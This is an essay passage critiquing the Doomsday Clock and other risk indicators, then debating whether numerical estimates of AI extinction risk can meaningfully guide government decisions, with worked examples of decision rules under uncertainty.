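*The Death of the Doomsday Clock* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026) asks what a four-second change means when the Clock was already at 89 seconds to midnight. The question has no answer because the Clock's seconds don't measure a defined quantity.

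One could try to infer a probability from the Clock's setting. According to the Bulletin's 1991 editorial, republished as *A new era* (2023), the founders designed the Clock with a 15-minute range. If 15 minutes meant no danger and midnight meant certain catastrophe, the 2026 setting of 85 seconds would imply a probability of about 91%, and the 1991 setting of 17 minutes would imply −13%. Alternatively, the risk could be inversely proportional to the time left, which would make it 12 times as high in 2026 as in 1991. On the first reading, the 1991 move was 105 times as large as the 2026 move. On the second, the 1991 move cut the risk by 41% and the 2026 move raised it by 5%. The board has never endorsed either reading.

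The size of a move also depends on how much room is left. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* criticizes the Clock's "faux precision" and notes that Langsdorf's arbitrary starting point left little space to move forward. The last six moves were 30, 30, 20, 10, 1 and 4 seconds. When the board moved the hand one second in 2025, it said the world was already so close to catastrophe that even a single second should count as a sign of extreme danger. The hand moved three minutes in 1974, when India first tested a nuclear device, and ten seconds in 2023, mostly because of the war in Ukraine, but this doesn't mean the Indian test was 18 times as dangerous as the war.

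Even the order of the settings is hard to interpret, because the meaning of midnight has changed. In 1953 the Bulletin wrote of atomic explosions striking midnight "for Western civilization". It first considered climate change in 2007, and now also considers biological threats, AI and disinformation. Adding a hazard raises the total risk counted even if no danger has grown. Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war falls from 1% to 0.8%, and the board starts counting a second hazard whose risk stays at 0.3%. The counted total rises to about 1.1%, so the clock should move closer to midnight even though the combined risk from the two hazards fell.

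Midnight is also a poor image for climate change, which has no single moment of disaster. Scientific American describes famines, droughts and mass migration as drastic for civilisation but not quite the same as its destruction.

### The Clock during crises

If the Clock tracked the danger of nuclear war, it should have moved around the times when war came close.

| Episode | Setting at the time | Next move |
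|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 7 minutes | Back to 12 minutes in 1963 |
| Soviet satellites falsely report an American attack, September 1983 | 4 minutes | Forward to 3 minutes in January 1984 |
| Russia mistakes a Norwegian scientific rocket for a missile, January 1995 | 17 minutes | Forward to 14 minutes later that year |
| Russia invades Ukraine, February 2022 | 100 seconds | Forward to 90 seconds in January 2023 |

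The Bulletin did not move the Clock during the Cuban missile crisis because, Benedict says, too little was known at the time about the standoff or how it would end. The superpowers then set up a direct line between their leaders and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, so the Bulletin's first move after the crisis was away from midnight. Lawyers, Guns & Money wrongly describes the Clock as having been closest to midnight during the crisis, which is probably what most people would expect.

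The 1983 alarm didn't cause the Clock's move in 1984. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, judged that the warning was false, and the outside world didn't hear about the alarm for years. In a 1984 statement that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) republished, the editors cited the arms race and the breakdown of communication between the superpowers. The Bulletin's timeline, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, does list the 1995 rocket incident among the reasons for that year's move.

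UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020) criticizes the Clock but accepts that the Bulletin couldn't have reacted to near misses it didn't know about. A more serious problem is that the Bulletin doesn't revise old settings when new facts emerge. The setting for October 1962 is still seven minutes to midnight, although historians later learned that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. Anyone with a model of nuclear risk could add this fact and recalculate.

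Rabinowitch answered that the Clock should reflect basic changes in the continuous level of danger, not every rise and fall in international tension. But if most of the risk comes from brief crises, those who set the Clock each year have to allow for crises that haven't happened yet. In the earlier example of false alarms, 95% of the annual risk came from the 2% of the time the world spent in crisis.

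The Clock's record on long-term danger is also mixed. Airminded's *Five to* (2007) notes that the hand stood at two or three minutes to midnight for much of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had very few strategic warheads, and farther away in the 1960s, when a serious two-way nuclear war first became possible. If the 1950s settings are defended as a warning about where the arms race was heading, then the Clock would be measuring the direction of events in some years and existing danger in others.

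### The Bulletin's defence

Benedict writes that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool". She compares the board to a doctor who looks at test results, talks to the patient and the family, and then judges what could happen without treatment. The University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained* describes the Clock's aim as warning the public and inspiring action.

The comparison with a doctor is helpful up to a point. Doctors also reach useful conclusions without a formula, but they have seen many patients with the same symptoms and learned what happened to them. The board has only one case, and its outcome is not yet known. The Bulletin also sometimes makes forecasts about probability without giving numbers. In statements before 2017, it warned that "the probability of global catastrophe is very high", and in its 2026 statement it said that delay increases that probability.

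If the Clock is mainly a warning, it is better judged by its effect on people. Vuori (2010), in *A Timely Prophet?*, analyses the resets as attempts at "securitization", or presenting an issue as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. On this view, the board is trying to persuade people, so it doesn't matter what a second measures. It is uncertain whether the persuasion works. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), a reporter who has followed the announcements for a decade admits to feeling numb. The World Economic Forum (2017) quotes the critic Will Boisvert, who argues that apocalyptic images distract people from duller but larger risks and can get in the way of solving global problems. A warning that has pointed the same way for 16 years seems likely to lose some of its force.

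### The World Economic Forum's ranking

The World Economic Forum ranks risks using a yearly survey. Respondents rate the severity of about 30 risks from 1 to 7, over the next two years and over the next ten, and the Forum orders the risks by their average rating.

It is unclear whether a severity rating should account for likelihood. Someone who thinks a large asteroid would be devastating but will almost certainly not arrive could reasonably answer 7, for the damage if it hits, or 1, for the expected damage over the next ten years. A ranking also hides absolute changes, because the order would stay the same if every risk doubled.

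Until 2021 the survey's respondents rated likelihood and impact separately, which avoided the first problem. In the January 2020 edition, infectious disease ranked tenth for impact and wasn't among the ten most likely risks. A year later, during the Covid pandemic, it ranked first for impact and fourth for likelihood. The ranking is a good record of what well-connected people worry about, which tends to be what has just happened. The 2020 ranking is also hard to call wrong, because tenth place doesn't rule out any outcome.

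### Risk registers and their matrices

Many governments keep a register of possible national emergencies. The British register describes a "reasonable worst case" for each of nearly 90 risks, such as a pandemic or the failure of the electricity grid. Officials estimate the chance of each non-malicious event over five years and place it in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and above 25%. They also score the impact from 1 to 5, based on deaths, economic cost and several other kinds of harm. They then plot the risks on a matrix of 25 squares, with the worst in the top corner.

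The bands contain probabilities, but coarse ones, and the matrix can put two risks in the wrong order. For deaths, the top impact band starts at about 1,000. Take two invented risks, the second with the death toll from the register's 2023 pandemic scenario:

| Risk | Chance in five years | Deaths | Likelihood band | Impact band | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal flood | 6% | 2,000 | 4 | 5 | 120 |
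| Pandemic | 4% | 840,000 | 3 | 5 | 33,600 |

The flood ranks higher than the pandemic, even though the pandemic's expected death toll is 280 times as large. This happens because the matrix puts 2,000 and 840,000 deaths in the same impact band but separates likelihoods of 4% and 6% into different bands.

The error gets worse for the deadliest outcomes. An event with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in Britain, about 69 million people, would have an expected death toll of 69,000. It would fall in the lowest likelihood band and rank below both the flood and the pandemic. If the upper limit of each new impact band were five times that of the one before, the register would need six more bands to cover the whole population.

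Ord's estimate of one in six over a century, spread evenly, is about 0.9% over five years, which would fall in the register's second-lowest likelihood band. The superforecasters' estimate of 1% for extinction by 2100 would fall in the lowest band, which also includes probabilities as small as one in a billion. This lack of precision matters less for the register's purpose, because hospitals and fire services need to know what kind of emergency to prepare for, and a plausible scenario is more useful to them than an expected value.

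### Planetary boundaries

Planetary boundaries are limits on human changes to the environment. Johan Rockström and other scientists proposed them in 2009 for nine processes, including climate change, species loss, freshwater use and ocean acidification. For each process, researchers choose something to measure and estimate the range in which the danger of serious, possibly irreversible change starts to rise. They set the boundary at the cautious end of that range.

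The planetary boundary for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, and the zone of rising risk extends from there to 450. According to the Bulletin's 2026 statement, the current level is 150% of the preindustrial level, or roughly 420 parts per million, which is about 70% of the way through that zone. By 2025, researchers judged that humanity had crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries.

Unlike the Doomsday Clock, the nine planetary boundaries have units, and anyone with the right instruments can check the measurements. These can also show improvement, as they have for the ozone layer. But being 70% of the way through a boundary's zone of increasing risk doesn't mean a 70% chance of disaster. Crossing a boundary doesn't necessarily cause abrupt change either, and counting how many humanity has crossed treats all nine as equally important.

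The boundaries also don't measure how close humanity is to extinction. Researchers set them by comparison with the unusually stable conditions of the last 11,700 years, in which farming and cities developed. *Homo sapiens* survived in less stable climates for most of its history before that. Leaving the stable conditions could be terrible for billions of people without bringing humanity close to extinction.

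### Warning, tracking and deciding

The Clock is better than a probability at attracting attention. People remember "85 seconds to midnight", whereas an estimate of 0.38% by 2100 sounds negligible to some readers and enormous to others. Indicators built on measurements, such as warhead counts, treaties and carbon dioxide levels, are better than probabilities for tracking the causes of danger from year to year. They can change long before anyone learns whether a forecast for 2100 was right, and governments can set targets for them.

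Indicators without probabilities are much less help for choosing between dangers. A government with a limited budget has to decide which dangers to spend it on, but when asked whether nuclear weapons or climate change is the greater threat, Benedict answers that this is like standing in a burning house and arguing about whether smoke or a falling timber is the worse way to die. On Ord's figures, reducing the risk from engineered pandemics by 1% would prevent about three times as much existential risk as reducing the direct risk from nuclear war by 10%. Those figures may be badly wrong, but critics can replace them and see whether the answer changes, which they can't do with the Doomsday Clock's setting of 85 seconds to midnight.

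The Clock is also almost impossible to prove wrong. Benedict answers the objection that humanity had survived 68 years of warnings by saying that national leaders had so far heeded them. Either war or peace would then count in the warnings' favor, since peace would be taken as a sign that they had worked. Probabilities of extinction are nearly as hard to refute, as earlier sections showed, but forecasters can be scored on related questions that resolve sooner. The board's members could be scored in the same way if they published, with each new Clock setting, their probabilities for events in the coming year, such as a nuclear test or a new arms control agreement.

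## Whether the numbers mean anything

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and many critics attacked the number itself. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argued that people hear such a percentage as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting AI extinctions. Shendruk (2026) called it "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) complained that "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard and that nobody explains which outcomes would be similarly bad.

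In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what the numbers are for and points out that people also make predictions to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast can be useless for a decision. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer maker who forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether mainframes or laptops would supply it. Similarly, a government that knew the probability of extinction from AI was 3% still wouldn't know whether to worry more about designed pathogens or about systems that nobody can switch off.

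Forecasters can make a vague question precise by defining the outcome and the date, as Hubinger did. A more fundamental objection is that even a well-defined question about extinction has no meaningful numerical answer.

### What the probability of a single event could be

On the simplest account, a probability is a frequency. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* describes how sceptics think of an urn with 400 white balls and 600 black ones. A 60% chance of black means that about 60% of many draws would be black. On this account, extinction this century has no probability, because this century happens only once. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) list John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who doubted that unique events can have probabilities. The usual reply is that every event is unique in some way. Insurers, for example, can price a driver's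 risk only by ignoring most of what makes that driver different from others.

On another account, probability is a physical tendency. A radioactive atom has a 50% chance of decaying within its half-life, even if it is the only atom of its kind. If the world has a similar tendency towards extinction, there is a true figure to estimate, but nobody can measure it by watching one century.

Most published estimates are credences, which people often define by the bets someone would accept. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but a choice between two dangers avoids this problem. Suppose a machine will draw one ball from 1,000 in the year 2100 and kill everyone if the ball is red. You can remove either the machine or all risk that AI causes extinction by then. If you would remove the AI risk when 20 of the balls are red, but the machine when 40 are, your credence in extinction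 from AI by 2100 is between 2% and 4%. The number therefore has a clear meaning as a measure of what you believe, though sceptics doubt that it is also a guide to the actual risk.

### The reference-class objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that one-off events can have probabilities. They object to governments relying on a probability that nobody can justify, and see only three ways to justify one.

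One way to estimate a probability is to use a reference class, a set of similar past events. For extinction from AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that choosing a reference class always takes some intuition. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, could have counted as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. But an insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by only 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, while estimates of AI risk vary by orders of magnitude.

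A tested theory could make up for the lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies and governments will behave. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how often larger ones should happen. They also use data from nuclear weapons tests to help calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide.

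Narayanan and Kapoor think a superforecaster's record on other subjects is not a good reason to trust their estimate of AI risk, because the subjects are too different. Similarly, if someone who had predicted many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe them.

They also argue that no scoring rule can identify a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. In their example, the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that the first forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score.

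Those figures overstate the difficulty, because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, and most of the difference between their scores is luck. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a probability below 1%. With the logarithmic score, about 1,400 questions about such events would then be enough to tell the forecasters apart. That is a lot, but a tournament could ask them. Telling a one in a million risk from a one in 10,000 risk would take about 30,000 questions. Even then, the results would apply to extinction only if skill at forecasting rare bank failures or earthquakes carried over to it.

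Existing forecasting tournaments don't come close to testing whether people can estimate very small probabilities. Philip Tetlock, who helped create the superforecasting programme, concedes much of this to the programme's best-known critic, the statistician and former trader Nassim Taleb. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the US intelligence tournaments used questions about events to which experts had given probabilities between 10% and 90%. They see sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to improve accuracy less as events become rarer. A superforecaster's record on those questions is therefore no direct evidence that they can tell a one in a million risk from a 1% risk.

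Taleb's side thinks that even a perfect probability can be a poor guide to harm. In 2013 he and Tetlock tried to settle their differences in a joint paper. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, separate yes-or-no predictions from real losses, which vary in size. They never finished it, according to Karger and colleagues, partly because Tetlock didn't accept that making institutions sturdier could replace estimating probabilities. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, later put the problem in a formula. If P(x) is the chance of more than x deaths, and K is the threshold in the forecasting question, then

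Expected deaths from events above K = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, from K upwards

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a war that kills more than 10 million people. Multiplying the threshold by the probability gives 100,000 expected deaths, but this counts only the first 10 million deaths in such a war. Let P(x) be the probability of a war that kills more than x people. If P(x) falls in proportion to x^−0.5 up to the world population of 8 billion, including the deaths above 10 million raises the total to about 5.6 million. If it falls in proportion to x^−0.7, the total is about 2.2 million. Two people could therefore agree on the 1% but disagree greatly about how much to spend on prevention.

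This objection is serious for wars and epidemics but much weaker for extinction, because an event that kills everyone alive can't turn out to be larger than expected.

### Testing the replies

Defenders of the estimates reply that nobody can avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. A government that spends nothing on a danger treats it as too small to matter. Tetlock and colleagues also use this argument against the strictest versions of the precautionary principle. Unless somebody judges how likely the imagined disasters are, anyone with a frightening story could use the principle to veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

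But a choice alone doesn't reveal a probability. A government that refuses to fund AI safety may think extinction is very unlikely, or it may expect the money to be wasted. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* rejects the need for weights and recommends proposing several actions, criticising them and choosing the one that survives. Many committees work like this, though a critic who says a plan costs too much for such a remote danger is already using a rough probability. The bigger problem with the defenders' reply is that it would apply equally to a government that decided by tossing a coin. The reply shows that some weighting is unavoidable, but it gives no reason to trust any particular forecaster's weighting.

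Another reply is that credences need only be coherent with each other and respond properly to evidence. These requirements allow very different estimates. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 above 77%, while another, David Thorstad, put it at 1 in 5 million. Both estimates are coherent if each reviewer assigns the remaining probability to no catastrophe. Evidence ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one would move the first reviewer from 77% to 97% and Thorstad to 1 in 500,000. Thorstad would need about seven independent pieces of evidence this strong to reach even odds.

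Coherence does constrain extreme estimates, however. By the same arithmetic that limited the 2023 sceptics, Thorstad can give at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever learning something that would raise his estimate to 1%. Somebody whose estimate is 99.99% can give at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of ever learning something that would lower it to 50%. Few people are that sure of what they will learn about AI. Coherence doesn't settle whether 0.1% or 10% is right, but it is a good reason to doubt estimates much closer to zero or to certainty.

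The strongest reply is that people who use words instead of numbers can disagree without noticing. Tetlock's *How much better can we get* lists the ranges that people attach to common phrases. "Some chance" can mean anything from 5% to 42%, and "risky" anything from 11% to 83%. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times too high for that label. Without the number, they might have thought she was an ally. Ezra Karger says in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris that published estimates from experts and superforecasters help people find where they disagree, even if both groups are wrong.

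This works only when people mean the same event and the wording of the question hasn't determined their answers. A change in wording apparently lowered the public's estimates by a factor of 750,000. Someone could also accept this argument for using numbers in discussion and still think that no government should act on them.

There is good evidence that some people can forecast one-off events. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how the winning team of a large geopolitical tournament beat the simple average of the crowd through training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters. On more than 400 questions over four years, the team's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals and a control group. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowds on three forecasting platforms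 were right on 92% of true-or-false questions and were well calibrated, though these were their final forecasts, made when much of the relevant news was already known. Still, the collapse of a particular government in a particular year is a one-off event, so the results count heavily against Mill's and Keynes's doubts. They do little to answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who already accept that forecasting skill exists where evidence and feedback are plentiful.

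### Acting on a range

If the evidence can't support a single number, forecasters can give a range instead. In the theory of imprecise probability, a belief is a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) defines it as closed and convex, which means it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. For a single yes-or-no event, the set is an interval, such as 0.1% to 10%.

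Past data can produce such an interval too. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes a model by the statistician Peter Walley that uses a whole set of priors. Suppose each prior adds two imaginary years to the 81 real years without nuclear war, and the priors range from no war in either imaginary year to war in both. The annual risk then lies between 0/83 and 2/83, or 0 and 2.4%. Laplace's rule gives the midpoint. The lower end stays at zero until a war happens, so a government that acted only on the lower end would never prepare for a first nuclear war.

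Acting on a range therefore requires a decision rule. In an invented example, a government puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% to 10% and values the loss at $8,000 trillion, or $1 million for each person alive. It could do nothing, spend $10 billion on safety tests that cut the risk by 1% of its initial value, or join an international pause in AI development that costs $50 trillion and cuts the risk by 30% of its initial value. The table shows each policy's cost plus the remaining expected loss, in trillions of dollars.

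| Policy | If the risk is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.00 | 80 | 800 |
| Tests | 7.93 | 79 | 792 |
| Pause | 55.6 | 106 | 610 |

The tests are better than doing nothing at any risk above 0.0125%, which includes the whole range, so people who disagree a hundredfold about the danger can still agree to pay for them. The pause is the best choice only if the risk is above about 2.2%; below that, the tests are better. On these figures, the 2022 tournament's superforecasters, who put the risk at 0.38%, should reject the pause, while its AI experts, who put it at 3%, should support it.

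One rule is to choose the policy with the best worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes methods of this kind, which rank options by their lowest expected value over the set. Here the rule selects the pause. But the worst case is always at 10%, so the rest of the range doesn't affect the choice, and one alarmed forecaster can change the decision by widening the range.

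A second rule is to change course only if the new policy is better at every probability in the range. This rule selects the tests, but it would keep the pause if that were already in force, so it favours the existing policy. A third rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. Pausing when the risk is 0.1% would cost about $48 trillion more than testing, while testing when the risk is 10% would cost $182 trillion more than pausing. This rule therefore also selects the pause.

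The effects of a policy are just as uncertain as the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If the pause might raise the risk by a tenth of its size, its worst case becomes $930 trillion, and the first rule switches to the tests. A commenter on their essay points out that anyone who distrusts the forecasts should also distrust a confident claim that restrictions would backfire. The effect of the tests is uncertain too. If they cut the risk by a thousandth of its size instead of a hundredth, they would be worth only $8 billion at the bottom of the range, less than they cost.

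Values can matter more than either. If the government also counted future generations, making the loss 1,000 times larger, the pause would be the better choice even at 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile however unlikely it is that God exists.

### Resilience and confidence

The same credence can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose you have tossed one coin thousands of times and found it fair, and know nothing about the bias of another. You might give each a 50% chance of landing heads. After ten heads in a row from each, your estimate for the first should barely move, while Laplace's rule raises the second to 92%. A credence that changes little with new evidence, like your first one, is called resilient.

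The resilience of an estimate, meaning how little it is likely to change with new evidence, matters when a decision can wait, because research is more valuable when its results could change the decision. It makes no difference to a single bet that someone has to place now. Resilience is also a reason to attach confidence labels to estimates, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. A government given an estimate of "3%, low confidence" has reason to expect revisions and to prefer policies it can reverse.

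The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: the quality of the evidence, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor rate forecasts of AI risk poorly on the first two. The third is harder to judge. AI is changing quickly, so people should learn a lot in the next few years, but participants in the 2023 study of disagreement expected that answering even their best question would close only about 5% of the gap between them.

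Robust decision-making applies these ideas by testing each policy under many combinations of assumptions, looking for the conditions in which it fails, and changing it to fail less badly. In the example, the pause fails when the risk is low and the tests fail when it is high. A government could instead spend the $10 billion on preparing a pause, and start it only if evaluators find a warning sign agreed in advance. Suppose the sign has an 80% chance of appearing if the risk is 10%, and a 5% chance if it is 0.1%. Ignoring any other benefit of the tests, the expected total is about $648 trillion at the high risk and $10.4 trillion at the low one. The largest regret is $38 trillion, compared with $48 trillion for pausing at once.

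This plan depends on the warning coming before the catastrophe, and on a later pause working as well as an early one. People who fear a sudden loss of control reject both assumptions. The plan also needs forecasts, but these are easier to test. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them.

### What a government can justify

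Governments act on one-off probabilities. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama's advisers put the chance that he was in the compound at anywhere from 35% to 95%. Tetlock (2015) recounts in *Edge Master Class 2015* that Obama called it a coin flip and ordered the raid. But those advisers had intelligence about that particular building and would learn within hours who was right.

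Narayanan and Kapoor think the main difference is legitimacy. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would definitely hurt people who benefit from them, in order to prevent a speculative harm. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

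That is a strong argument against basing a ban on one survey's median. It is weaker as a general rule, because developers may also be imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, and reasonable people can disagree that this risk is negligible. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. This argument supports the tests in the example more clearly than the pause. Using a threshold also still requires an estimate, since someone has to judge whether the chance is above 1%.

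Officials may not be good at that judgement. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. If they judge AI risk the same way, asking them for a percentage could give a government an exaggerated official estimate.

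How much precision a government needs depends on the decision. Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference in practice. It would if some policy became worthwhile at 16%, but usually it wouldn't. In the example above, where the threshold is 2.2%, lowering the estimate from 3% to 0.38% reverses the choice, but raising it to 4% doesn't. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10% in late 2019. A change that large could plausibly have justified buying masks and tests.

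Units can also create false precision. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains why his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman left mathematical research for AI safety. His reasoning is that if mathematicians can reduce the risk by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This treats 0.1% as a tenth of a percentage point. Mathematicians would have to remove a hundredth of the risk if the total is 10%, which sounds possible, but all of it if the total is 0.1%.

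The opposite mistake is to treat a risk as zero because nobody can justify a number for it. Karger and colleagues imagine policymakers who ignore any risk below a "noticeability threshold" of 1%. The researchers would rather educate these policymakers than exaggerate the forecasts. In the example, a government that rounded 0.38% down to zero would refuse to spend $10 billion on tests worth about $300 billion. Leaving the risk out of a cost-benefit analysis because it is too uncertain has the same effect, although it looks more cautious than writing down a guess.

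Some choices can be made without knowing the level of risk. Karger and colleagues compare three policies: one reduces a risk by 1% and costs $1 million, one reduces it by 2% and costs $100 million, and one reduces it by 5% and costs $1 billion. If those percentages are shares of the existing risk, a government with $100 million set aside for one of these policies should choose the 2% reduction, whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. It needs to know the level of risk only to decide how much to set aside, or to compare AI with another hazard.

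Evaluating a policy always requires an estimate of what the policy would change, and a single P(doom) doesn't provide one. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates this with asteroids. If people would certainly deflect a dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction from one is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. A world without AI safety work is hard even to define, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. Forecasters could estimate the probability with and without the policy. But for the tests in the example, a forecaster who starts at 3% would have to answer 3% without them and 2.97% with them, a far smaller difference than anyone has shown they can judge.
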